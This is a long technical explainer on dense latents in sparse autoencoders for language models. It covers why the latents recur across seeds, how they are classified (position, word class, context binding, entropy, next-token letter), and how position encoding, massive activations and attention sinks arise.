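*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reported that the dense subspace recurs across SAEs trained on the same language model with different random seeds. The seed sets only the SAE's starting weights, so this is further evidence that the subspace comes from the model. The individual latents within the subspace do not recur, which is a reason not to treat a particular dense latent as a unit of the model.

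A short calculation shows why a subspace can recur when its latents do not. Suppose the model stores two independent quantities along two directions at right angles, and each is non-zero on a fraction $p$ of tokens. An SAE with latents along these directions, one pair for each, needs $2p$ active latents per token on average. Now turn both of the SAE's axes by 45 degrees. Whenever either quantity is non-zero, both new axes usually have a non-zero value, so the SAE needs $2(1-(1-p)^2)$ active latents. The ratio of the two is

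$$\frac{2\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)}{2p} = 2 - p$$

For quantities that occur on 1% of tokens, the turned axes need almost twice as many active latents as the true axes, so the sparsity penalty strongly favours the true axes. The ratio falls to 1.5 when the quantities occur on 50% of tokens, and to 1 when both occur on every token. In that last case the penalty does not favour the true axes over any others, and the starting weights can determine which axes the SAE learns.

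Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the model's true dense representations without aligning with them, because the latents occur together so often that other combinations reconstruct the activations just as well. They suspect that some latents that respond to the starts of both sentences and paragraphs are mixtures of this kind.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed study of the mechanism in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The directions spanned by this second group in one SAE accounted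 well for those in the others, so these latents were not simply noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues then reproduced the effect with artificial data. They placed 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs could find the plane, but the directions they learned inside it varied from seed to seed.

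The study supports the mechanism but doesn't replicate the workshop result. The unstable latents in GPT-2 had a mean density of 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. These averages don't show how the few dense latents behaved. The sparsity penalty can leave the directions undetermined because of crowding in a low-dimensional subspace or because of near-constant activity, and only near-constant activity is specific to dense latents.

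The type of SAE also affects how much the seed matters. At similar levels of sparsity, about 10% of latents were unstable in TopK SAEs, 3% in JumpReLU SAEs and less than 1% in ReLU SAEs, though the ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Training TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens still left about 8% of their latents unstable. So which latents appear in a reading depends partly on how the SAE was trained, as well as on the language model.

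As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, even though automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. The same control would be useful for dense latents. Counting them in such a model, and checking whether their subspace recurs, would show how much of that subspace depends on what the model has learned. Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that the activations contain something dense, but not how much of it is learned, since the architecture and the statistics of text might produce some of it without any learning.

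### Dense latents made of sparse features

Even a subspace that the model has learned may contain no dense features. Suppose 30 features each occur independently on 2% of tokens, and their directions all have a component along the same line. At least one of them is then present on $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%, of tokens. An SAE could use one dense latent for the shared component, which would fire on nearly half of all tokens, and sparser latents for the rest.

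Removing the shared line and training again would make the dense latent disappear with no other to replace it, as Sun and colleagues observed in their experiment, because the remaining parts of the 30 features are sparse. The line would probably also recur across seeds. Neither experiment can therefore distinguish a dense feature from the common part of many sparse ones. Sun and colleagues hypothesise that some dense latents are "a noisy aggregation of sparse features" and describe telling the two apart as an open challenge.

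If SAEs combine sparse features because they have too few latents, larger SAEs should have fewer dense ones. Dense latents appeared at both sizes in the retraining experiment, but the larger SAE had only twice as many latents as the smaller. A much wider range of sizes would be a better test, although even a very large SAE might keep a latent for the shared component if that lowers the loss.

Both the workshop abstract and the later paper report that some dense latents align unusually closely with the SAE's constant vector. This alignment is also hard to interpret, because the latents might only be adjusting a badly chosen constant, or they might represent a real dense quantity whose average isn't zero. The constant has to contain such a quantity's typical value, so the latents would represent departures from that value and align with the constant.

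To show that the model uses a dense direction, researchers need a different kind of experiment, in which they change the activation along that direction and observe the effect on the model's output. Sun and colleagues did this for some groups of dense latents, and looked for recognisable patterns in the activations or weights of others. They did most of this work on JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity per layer. They say they have explained less than half of the dense latents.

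## What do the explained dense latents represent?

The dense latents that Sun and colleagues could explain fall into six classes. One class follows position in the text. Latents in the other five respond to a token's word class, a topic that differs from text to text, the model's uncertainty about the next token, the next token's first letter, or the direction along which the activations vary most. Most classes are common in only some layers, so what a dense latent likely represents depends on its layer.

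The team sorted latents with one automatic test per class and chose a cut-off for each test that seemed reasonable. It did not expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed two tests, the team put it in the class with the more trusted test, so the class sizes depend partly on how the team ranked the tests.

### Three groups of layers

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. For each pair of layers, Sun and colleagues took the latents with a density above 0.2 and measured the angles between the subspaces they span in the two layers. The angles are near 0° when the subspaces overlap almost completely and near 90° when they have almost nothing in common. The median angles were low among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22. The last few layers differed from all earlier ones.

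For comparison, the team did the same with 100 random non-dense latents per layer and found angles near 90° everywhere. This control is weak because two random samples of 100 latents out of 16,000 would rarely contain the same feature, even if every feature persisted from layer to layer. But the three groups also match the test results, in which latents for word classes and position are common early on, topic latents appear in the middle, and latents that shape the output appear at the end.

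The number of dense latents is steady from layer 5 to layer 23. In layers 0 to 4 it fluctuates at the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, mostly because of word-class latents, but not at 0.2 or 0.3. Sun and colleagues attribute these fluctuations to chance differences between SAE training runs. A word-class latent may therefore count as dense at one layer and narrowly miss the threshold at the next, although the model has hardly changed.

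### Word classes in the early layers

To find word-class latents, the team ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English with a grammatical tag on every word. They then measured how well a token's word class predicts whether a latent fires. Single classes such as verbs were poor predictors, though nouns and proper nouns together did well. The team therefore combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words".

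The measure was the AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. When both the predictor and the outcome are yes-or-no variables, it reduces to

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + P(M \mid F) - P(M \mid \text{not } F)}{2}$$

where $M$ means that the token is a meaningful word and $F$ that the latent fires. Many dense latents in the early layers reached about 0.8, and the cut-off for the class was 0.75. An AUC of 0.8 means that meaningful words are 60 percentage points more common among the tokens on which the latent fires than among the rest. If the latent fires on 40% of tokens and half of all tokens are meaningful words, the two shares are 86% and 26%.

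The association is real but loose, and the team arrived at the combined class only after the narrower ones had failed. It also reported no experiment that changes these latents and observes the effect on the model. Meaningful words differ from words like "the" and "after" in other ways too, such as being rarer, so such a latent might track a token's frequency rather than its grammar.

In the ferry sentence, a latent of this kind would probably fire on "ferry", "left", "Bergen" and "storm". Its firing shows only that the token is probably a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, which anyone can see from the word itself. A reader could easily mistake it for a latent about sea travel, because those four words summarise the story. One latent in layer 3 is more selective and fires on proper nouns.

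In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson describe similar latents in a much larger dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what some of the model's layers compute from an activation instead of rebuilding the activation itself. Chen and Batson had plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features. The densest responds to content words, and others respond to newlines, commas, places where a sentence could end and places where it probably won't.

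They were surprised that such features existed, because a dictionary of that size has ample room to split a broad feature into many narrow ones. Because these features had not been split, they suspected that all ten have some interpretable role. This counts somewhat against the idea that dense latents appear only because a dictionary is too small to separate the sparse features inside them. The evidence is informal, though, and the readings of the six features are "best attempts".

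The transcoder's dense features did not form antipodal pairs. The two features closest to opposite in meaning, one for likely and one for unlikely sentence endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect pairs in a transcoder, since two opposite directions in an activation need not correspond to two computations with opposite effects. Someone used to looking for pairs in SAE readings should therefore not expect them in transcoder readings.

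### Latents that change topic with the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long unbroken stretches of text. A latent that fired at random on 30% of tokens would stay active for only about 1.4 tokens at a time, so chance can't explain these stretches. Antipodal pairs often switch which latent is active when the text changes topic, and the topics differ from text to text. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while latent 2009, the other half of its pair, fired on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

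Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents. They suggest that the direction works like a computer register, which can hold different contents at different times. On this view, the topic that latent 7541 represents depends on the text.

When the team gave a language model five stretches on which latent 7541 fired, all from the same text, the explanations were specific, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. When the stretches came from different texts, the explanations became vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". The team concedes that they would expect some of this loss of specificity for any latent, because an explanation based on a single text may describe the text instead of the latent.

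It therefore tested whether the directions have an effect on what the model writes:

1. Give the model a text of at least 400 tokens that ends after a line break, and collect the stretches of five or more tokens on which each latent of a pair fired.
2. Let the model continue the text normally.
3. Let it continue twice more, once steered towards each latent. Steering means removing the pair's subspace from the activation at the last token and then adding one latent's direction, at twice the strength it had earlier in the text.
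4. Ask another language model, as a judge, whether each continuation is more like the stretches for one latent, more like those for the other, or unclear.

The score is the share of changed verdicts that went in the intended direction. A pair needed more than 75% to count as context-binding. Changes unrelated to the steering would score about 50%, so a pair at the cut-off has an effect but is far from fully reliable. The pair 15275 and 11449 in layer 13 scored 81.5%.

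Sun and colleagues also had the judge compare continuations with stretches from other texts. They report results for 11 of the highest-scoring pairs, all in layers 12 to 17. The judge answered "unclear" in 2.4% to 5.1% of cases when the stretches came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. For the pair 7541 and 2009, the rates were 4.3% and 71%.

These results show that the directions influence what the model writes about, but the results might also be explained by the latents representing something general that nobody has named. Sun and colleagues say this is difficult to rule out. If 7541 represented background on the main subject and 2009 represented current events, steering towards background would produce facts about the casino in one text and about healthcare in the other, because the text is still in the prompt and supplies the details. These two labels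 fit both examples, but two texts are far too few to support them.

The "unclear" rates are consistent with both explanations. A judge who goes by topic would answer "unclear" under either one, because a continuation about a casino resembles neither the healthcare passages nor the press-conference passages of another text. It would help to know the rates for a latent with a familiar general meaning, such as the past tense.

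A stronger test would use many texts about the same two topics and vary their order and roles. If latent 7541 always fired on whichever topic had a certain role, it would be a general latent. If its topic depended on the text in a way that no general rule predicted, binding would be the better explanation.

Under either explanation, a switch from one latent of the pair to the other may mark a change of subject, and two stretches on which the same latent fires probably have something in common within that text. The reader has to work out what they have in common from the text being inspected, because a description of 7541 written after reading about casinos does not help predict what it responds to in a text about ferries.

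### Uncertainty about the next token

The two remaining classes with a recognisable function relate to the end of the model, where the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The residual stream has large values along some directions that hardly affect these scores. Sun and colleagues suspected that some dense latents exist to reconstruct these directions, and Stolfo and colleagues had already linked dense latents to a subspace of the unembedding matrix.

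For each latent in the layer 25 SAE, the team calculated what fraction of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions that least affect the output of $W_U$. The fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6% of latents, leaving roughly 65 of the 16,384 above the cut-off. Of these, 75% are dense, and they make up 40% of all dense latents at that layer. The cut-off is lenient, because a fraction of 0.2 means that only 4% of the squared length lies in those ten directions.

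A direction that barely affects the scores can still affect the prediction, because the model rescales the vector before applying $W_U$. This step, called RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Split the vector $x$ into a part $x_0$ along the ignored directions and a part $x_s$ at right angles to them. Leaving aside a learned scale for each coordinate, the scores are approximately

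$$z \approx \sqrt{n}\;\frac{W_U^{\top} x_s}{\sqrt{\lVert x_s\rVert^2 + \lVert x_0\rVert^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of entries in $x$. The ignored part has dropped out of the numerator but not the denominator, so a larger $x_0$ shrinks all the scores together.

Smaller scores make the model less certain. Suppose only three next tokens are possible, with scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the entropy, a measure of the prediction's uncertainty, is 0.64 bits. If $x_0$ grows from zero until the whole vector is twice as long, the scores become 2, 1 and 0. The tokens keep the same ranking, but their probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy rises to 1.20 bits.

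To test whether dense latents take part in this, Sun and colleagues removed the information along one latent's direction at a time by fixing the activation there at a constant. They did this on 10,000 tokens of web text for latents with a fraction above 0.3, and compared the change in entropy with that for 50 random latents. Some of the aligned latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones did. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and removing its pair lowered the entropy. The effect shrank substantially when they held the rescaling factor at its original value.

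This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the five classes. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$ come after layer 25, so when the rescaling factor is held fixed, the direction can affect the output only through $W_U$. The combined activation of 14325 and its partner, 13748, also correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output.

But the evidence covers only part of the class, because some aligned latents had a negligible effect on entropy. The team speculates that these carry other internal signals. A latent belongs to the class because of where its encoder points, and its link with entropy has to be shown separately for each latent.

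If latent 14325 fires on "after" in the ferry sentence, a reader learns something about how sure the model is of the next word, but nothing about storms. Anyone who runs the model can get the same information more directly by calculating the entropy from its output. When another aligned latent fires, a reader can't yet infer even that much, and the words these latents fire on don't help because they form no recognisable pattern.

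### The first letter of the next token

To find latents that favour a letter, Sun and colleagues multiplied each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which shows how the latent changes the score of every token. For each latent, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores it raises most and the 100 whose scores it lowers most. A latent passed if at least 90% of either list began with the same character. In layer 25, 114 latents passed, including 21 dense latents, which were 20% of the dense latents at that layer.

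Some of these latents are broad and others narrow. One latent for R has a density of 0.16, and 98 of its 100 tokens start with that letter. Others activate mostly on tokens with longer beginnings, such as "br" or "sl", and have a density of 0.006. The team describes this as feature splitting, in which an SAE learns several narrow latents alongside a general one. Letter latents are dense only in the final layer.

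This test uses only the weights of the SAE and the model, so it shows how a latent would affect the scores but not whether the model relies on it. The team reports no experiment that removes a letter latent. This limitation matters less here than it would in an earlier layer, because no later layer can transform the direction before it reaches the output. The test also doesn't distinguish latents that promote a letter from latents that suppress it.

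Letter latents are easy to misread because they concern the next token. If a latent that promotes L fires on "ferry", it raises the scores of continuations such as "left" and "landed". Goel, Kauvar and Turner, writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describe two usual ways to find out what a feature represents, which are to look at the texts that activate it most strongly and to look at the output tokens it promotes. For a letter latent, the first method would produce a list of unrelated words, while the second would show the letter at once.

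Even when a reader knows which letter a latent is for, its firing does not reliably predict that the next token will begin with that letter. A latent for U has a density of 0.11. If 2% of tokens begin with U, then even if the latent fired before every one of them, they would account for only 18% of its firings. So it can only be one of many small influences on the model's choice. When it fires, a reader may infer that the model is slightly raising or lowering the probability of a group of spellings, but can infer very little about the meaning of the sentence.

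### The direction of greatest variance

The last class is the antipodal pair that reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. A latent qualifies if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with this component. When Sun and colleagues varied the L0 and the number of latents of SAEs at layer 12, the pair remained and few other latents met the threshold. The pair is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one SAE's settings.

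The meaning of the direction is unknown. The latents are generally not interpretable from the texts on which they fire, and the team found no function for them. When one is active, a reader learns only that the token lies towards one end of the model's most variable axis. The cut-off is fairly loose, because a cosine of 0.75 leaves 44% of the decoder direction's squared length outside the principal component.

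### What remains unexplained

Coverage is best at the end of the model. At layer 25, the entropy and letter tests together pick out up to 60% of the dense latents, or somewhat fewer if some pass both. But many latents in the entropy class have no demonstrated function, so the share that anyone understands is smaller.

More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and some of these may be mixtures that no single label would fit. Chen and Batson similarly suggest that the four features they could not interpret might be parts of a subspace that makes sense only as a whole. Other unexplained latents may have a simple meaning that the tests missed. For example, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the earlier workshop abstract, mentions latents that fire on numeric data, which have no class of their own in the later paper. Nobody seems to have published a fuller classification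 since.

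## Which latents track position in the text?

Position latents are the remaining class in Sun and colleagues' taxonomy, and latent B in the ferry sentence is an invented example of one. They are easiest to study in GPT-2 small before its first layer, where only the token and its position can affect an activation.

### Before the first layer

GPT-2 small learned one vector for each token in its vocabulary and another for each of the 1,024 positions in its context. The residual stream starts out as the sum of the two:

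$$x_{t,p} = E_t + P_p$$

Here $E_t$ is the vector of token $t$ and $P_p$ is the vector of position $p$. One SAE for this point in the model has 24,576 latents and learned from contexts of 128 tokens. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so only about 6.4 million different inputs are possible within that length. It is practical to run every one of them through the SAE and give each latent a position score:

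$$\text{score}_i = \max_{p}\;\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t} f_i(E_t + P_p)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The formula averages the latent's activation over all tokens at each position and keeps the highest average. A latent for a particular word scores close to zero because it is silent on almost the whole vocabulary. A position latent fires on nearly any token that stands in the right place, so its score is high.

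Only about 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, have high scores. Each responds to a range of positions, so its activation plotted against position looks like a bump. There are fewer of these latents than positions because the vectors of neighbouring positions are very similar, and the sparsity penalty discourages separate latents for nearly the same direction. The latents listed for a token include some that depend on the word and fire wherever it appears, plus some weaker ones that depend on the position and would also fire for another word there.

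A bump-shaped latent is not necessarily dense. If it fires at 20 positions, its density is 0.16 in a corpus of 128-token contexts. In a corpus of 1,024-token contexts, its density would be 0.02 if it did not fire after the 128th token. Whether a density limit of 0.1 hides such a latent therefore depends on how long the texts in the reference corpus are.

### Past the training length

GPT-2 small accepts longer texts than this SAE was trained on, but after the 128th token the SAE's reconstructions are worse than random vectors of similar norm. Many latents still fire on these later tokens. Position latents respond as if the token were much earlier in the text, and content latents fire on the wrong words. For example, a latent that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fires on "leep" late in the context.

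The reason is visible in the input that latent $i$ receives:

$$z_i = w_i\cdot E_t + w_i\cdot P_p + b_i$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder direction and $b_i$ is a constant. For a content latent, training keeps the middle term small at the positions that occur in the training data, but nothing keeps it small at later ones. Suppose that an arrow token contributes 8 to the sum, "leep" contributes 0.5 and the constant is −3. At position 50, where the position contributes almost nothing, the arrow gives 5 and "leep" gives −2.5, so only the arrow activates the latent. If position 600 happens to contribute 4, "leep" gives 1.5 and the latent fires. (These numbers are invented.) The errors of the position latents have a similar cause, since the SAE has no latents for the later position vectors and has to describe them with the ones it has.

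Given a long document, such an SAE would produce a sensible list of latents for the opening and an increasingly inaccurate one after that. However, the evidence comes from a few days of exploratory work on one SAE, and the problem may not be widespread. Most newer models use rotary position encoding, which affects only how tokens attend to one another, instead of adding a learned position vector to the residual stream. SAEs for Pythia, a family of open models with rotary encoding, don't seem to have this problem. A little extra training on longer contexts might also fix the GPT-2 SAE.

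Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on even shorter contexts of 64 tokens. These SAEs read from a deeper layer, so the layer-0 result doesn't prove that they fail in the same way, but it is a reason to be careful with their output on longer texts.

### Two broad latents in layer 8

The two densest latents in those SAEs track position. One grows stronger towards the end of the context and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other grows stronger towards the beginning and is active on about 35%, but it does not respond to the first position, where the model's activation is abnormally large.

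Gao and colleagues had the impression that the TopK rule was probably cutting off the weaker values of both latents, which would otherwise fire more often. The densities are consistent with this. If the two latents never fire together, neither is active on about a quarter of tokens. These would be the tokens near the middle of the context, where both values are low and other latents fill the $k$ places. The two latents may therefore be the positive and negative halves of one quantity that is zero at the middle of the context, but Gao and colleagues do not say whether the latents' directions are opposite.

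These results don't show that the bumps of layer 0 have merged into two broad latents by layer 8. Gao and colleagues looked by hand at only the densest latents, so they would probably have missed a latent that covered five positions out of 64, which would have a density of at most 0.08.

### Distance from the start of the context, paragraph and sentence

Sun and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B more systematically. They ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through the model and, for each dense latent, projected every residual stream vector onto the latent's decoder direction. They then compared the projection with the token's distance from the beginning of the input, the last newline and the last full stop, which stand in for the start of the context, the paragraph and the sentence.

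The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which measures how well the ranking of all tokens by projection agrees with their ranking by distance. $\rho$ is 1 if the projection always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls. A latent passed if $\rho$ was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Both signs count because one latent of an antipodal pair rises where the other falls.

The team used projections instead of activations because it suspected that the direction itself encodes position, even on tokens where the latent is below its threshold. Projections are suitable for testing whether the model represents position. But someone reading the latents token by token sees only the activations, which may show the same quantity over only part of its range.

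The cut-off is also lenient. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in the ranks, so most of what moves such a latent may be something else. And the test can only find latents that mostly rise or mostly fall. Suppose that a projection is high on a share $w$ of the positions, centred a fraction $m$ of the way through the context, and equally low everywhere else. Then

$$|\rho| = \sqrt{12}\;\Big|m - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big|\;\sqrt{\frac{w}{1-w}}$$

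| Where the projection is high | $\lvert\rho\rvert$ with distance from the start |
|---|---|
| Last half of the context | 0.87 |
| First tenth | 0.52 |
| A tenth, centred a quarter of the way through | 0.29 |
| Middle tenth | 0 |

The last two follow position perfectly but still fail, as would most of the bumps in the layer-0 SAE. The search therefore gives a minimum for the number of position latents in Gemma 2 2B. It did not include latents with a density below 0.1.

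Even so, the latents that passed stood out clearly from the rest. Context latents occur throughout the model, while sentence and paragraph latents are prominent only before layer 10. The team shows one of each kind from layer 5. Latent 697 tracks position in the context, latent 8680 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs, and latent 4341 to the beginnings of sentences. Latent 4341 activates especially strongly on topic sentences, so its strength seems to depend on the sentence's role as well as the token's position in it.

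Sun and colleagues also added newlines to a text purely as formatting. These did not affect latent 8680, which suggests that it tracks real paragraph breaks and that distance from the last newline only roughly approximates what it tracks. If so, the correlation understates how well the latent tracks paragraphs, because web text contains many newlines that don't start one. This is a single illustrated example, but it points to a difference between the kinds of position latent. A context latent would behave the same way on any text of the same length, whereas a paragraph latent shows where the model places a paragraph break, which gives some information about the text's structure, though not its topic.

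### Why sentences and paragraphs are hard to tell apart

Latents that correlate strongly with the distance from the last full stop also tend to correlate with the distance from the last newline. This is partly because a new paragraph also starts a new sentence, so the two distances are nearly the same throughout the paragraph's first sentence.

If every paragraph consists of two sentences of 20 tokens, the correlation between the sentence and paragraph distances is about 0.5. With four such sentences it falls to 0.25, and with one it is 1. Suppose a latent tracks only position in the sentence and has a correlation of 0.8 with the sentence distance. In text with two-sentence paragraphs, its expected correlation with the paragraph distance is about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. This is right at the cut-off, so the latent could be classified as a paragraph latent even though it doesn't represent paragraphs.

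Sun and colleagues counted any latent that passed both tests as a sentence latent, so they probably undercounted paragraph latents. They suspect that some of the latents that passed both tests really do track a mixture of the two quantities.

The second sentence of a paragraph can help distinguish these cases, because at its start the distance from the sentence start resets to zero while the distance from the paragraph start keeps growing. A latent that tracks only sentence position should respond there as it did at the start of the first sentence. One that tracks only paragraph position should continue its earlier trend, and one that tracks both should fall somewhere in between.

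### Why keep count at every token?

Sun and colleagues think that position latents are dense because position always matters to the next prediction. They report no experiment that changes a position latent and measures the effect on the model. The best evidence from such an experiment concerns a different boundary, the end of a line.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to keep a running count of the characters since the last newline, because the first word that won't fit can't be identified early in the line. It also has to calculate how many characters are left and whether the next word will fit.

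The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. Removing the main directions from one early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, swapping in the average activation for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. So the count is present on most tokens but strongly affects the model's predictions on only a few. This may be true of many position latents, and would explain how a latent can be real yet have no visible connection with the word on which it fires.

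Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the character count in a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once. Each has a bump-shaped response, much like the position latents in layer 0 of GPT-2. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two of the ten are active at most counts, so their average density on such text is about 0.2.

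These results also call for some caution about the correlation test. A single direction predicts the character count very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the model represents the count along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, which lets it distinguish more values than a straight line would. A high correlation with one latent's direction therefore doesn't show that the model stores position along that direction alone, since the latent may be one piece of a curve.

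### Position in models with rotary encoding

Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding, so its context latents are slightly puzzling. In such a model the score that decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ is

$$\ell_{ij} = q_i^{\top} R(i-j)\,k_j$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from the residual stream at the two tokens and $R$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between them. Sentence and paragraph latents present no difficulty, since a model can measure how far back the last full stop is. But nothing in the formula contains a token's distance from the start of the text.

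The residual stream still contains information about position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a way to extract it from Pythia models. The method runs the model on 32 sequences, each a BOS token followed by 127 random tokens, and averages the mid-network residual stream at each position across the sequences. Random tokens have no topic or grammar, so any systematic difference between positions must come from position itself.

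Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced the position signal in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. One source is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, if the token at position $i$ (counting from zero) spreads its attention evenly, each of the $i+1$ available tokens gets a share of $1/(i+1)$. The amount copied from the first token shrinks with this share, so it indicates the token's position. About 96% of the drop in this share over 1,024 positions happens in the first 25.

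Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variance in attention scores absolute position explains beyond what the distance between two tokens explains. In Llama 3.2 3B, this share was 0.296 for the first five positions, 0.080 for the next seven, 0.032 for the thirteen after that, and small from there on. In Llama, the average was nearly the same for random tokens as for natural text.

When the team removed the causal mask, the effect fell to between 9% and 35% of its original size. The team attributes the remainder to the residual stream, and about 40% of that remainder at early positions in Llama 3.2 3B to the embedding of the BOS token. The contributions of the mask and the stream are not fully separate, because the scores $\ell_{ij}$ are computed before the mask is applied, so the mask can affect them only through what earlier layers have already written to the stream. The stream's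 contribution is the important one for SAEs, because anything in the stream is available for a latent to reconstruct.

This conflicts somewhat with the results from Gemma 2 2B, where latents correlate with position over 1,024 tokens, not only the first 25. But the two studies measure different things. A rank correlation gives as much weight to a tiny difference between positions 600 and 700 as to a large one between positions 1 and 2, provided noise doesn't hide it. A model may also store position without its attention scores depending on it much. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicts position from Llama 3.2 1B, the effect on the scores fell by only 3%, which suggests that many directions encode position.

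Public SAEs for rotary models also contain bump-shaped latents. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the line-break study with open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. It ranks latents by how much their average activation varies with the number of characters since the last newline, so it finds bumps as well as slopes. Latent 126269 in an SAE for layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B peaks near character 62, and latent 44341 in one for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B peaks near character 69. In both models, the peaks of the top 20 latents cover almost the whole line.

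The latents in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAE were less tidy. This may again be partly due to the training length, since ten wrapped lines are far longer than 64 tokens. But predicting the character count directly from GPT-2's activations also worked poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.36, compared with 0.79 for Llama and 0.87 for Gemma. GPT-2 seems to be worse at the task itself, since it predicted line breaks correctly less than 20% of the time, compared with 78% for Gemma 2 9B.

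T-Tech also compared the latents' activation curves with their automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia. The descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the connection with position. An explainer given only passages of text will naturally base its description on the words, even for a latent that fires around the 62nd character of a line whatever the words there are.

A quick way to find latents that track position in the context is to run many sequences of random tokens through the model and SAE, then check whether each latent's average activation changes with position. This extends the layer-0 position score to deeper layers and to rotary models, and it detects rises and falls that a rank correlation would miss. It can't find latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph, because random tokens don't form sentences. Finding those requires real text with the boundaries moved,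 as Sun and colleagues did by adding newlines.

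## Why does the first token have such large activations?

Position latents mostly change gradually along a text, but the first position is unlike the others. In LLaMA2-13B, an open model from Meta, the median size of a coordinate in the residual stream is about 0.4, while two coordinates at the first token reach about 1,264 and 781. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the dense-latent study, named such values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count a value as massive if it is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

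Whatever word or symbol it is, the first token also receives much of the attention of later tokens, which makes it an attention sink. The usual explanation of its large coordinates starts from this attention pattern.

### A place for unused attention

Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information between tokens in parallel. At token $i$, a head gives every available token $j$ a score $\ell_{ij}$ and turns the scores into weights:

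$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{\ell_{im}}} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The value vector $v_j$ is what the head can copy from token $j$, and $o_i$ is the head's output at token $i$. Softmax, which converts the attention scores into weights, makes the weights add up to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight, even when none of them has anything useful to copy.

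Many heads are in this situation most of the time. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies information about what came next, but ordinary text often has no useful earlier occurrence. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) reports three induction heads in GPT-2 small that gave between 79% and 97% of their attention to the BOS token on ordinary text. Li also measured attention on strings of random tokens repeated once. Induction heads still attended to the BOS token on the first copy, but on the second they gave most of their attention to the matching tokens in the first.

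The sink works like a threshold that a match has to exceed to get most of the attention. As an invented example, suppose 100 tokens are available, the first has a score of 8 and the other 99 have a score of 0. The first token gets about 97% of the attention. If one of the others is a match and scores 10 instead, it gets 88% and the first token's share drops to 12%.

The first token is a good place for the unused attention weight because every later token can attend to it. Its value vectors are also small, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports these small value vectors in LLaMA3-8B.

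### How the large coordinates form

The model needs some way to recognise the first token, and the causal mask provides one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own vector, while the output at later tokens is a weighted average of several value vectors.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, calculate how averaging affects the size of this output. They assume that all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a common direction, but are otherwise independent. If a head gives the available tokens weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of its output is

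$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

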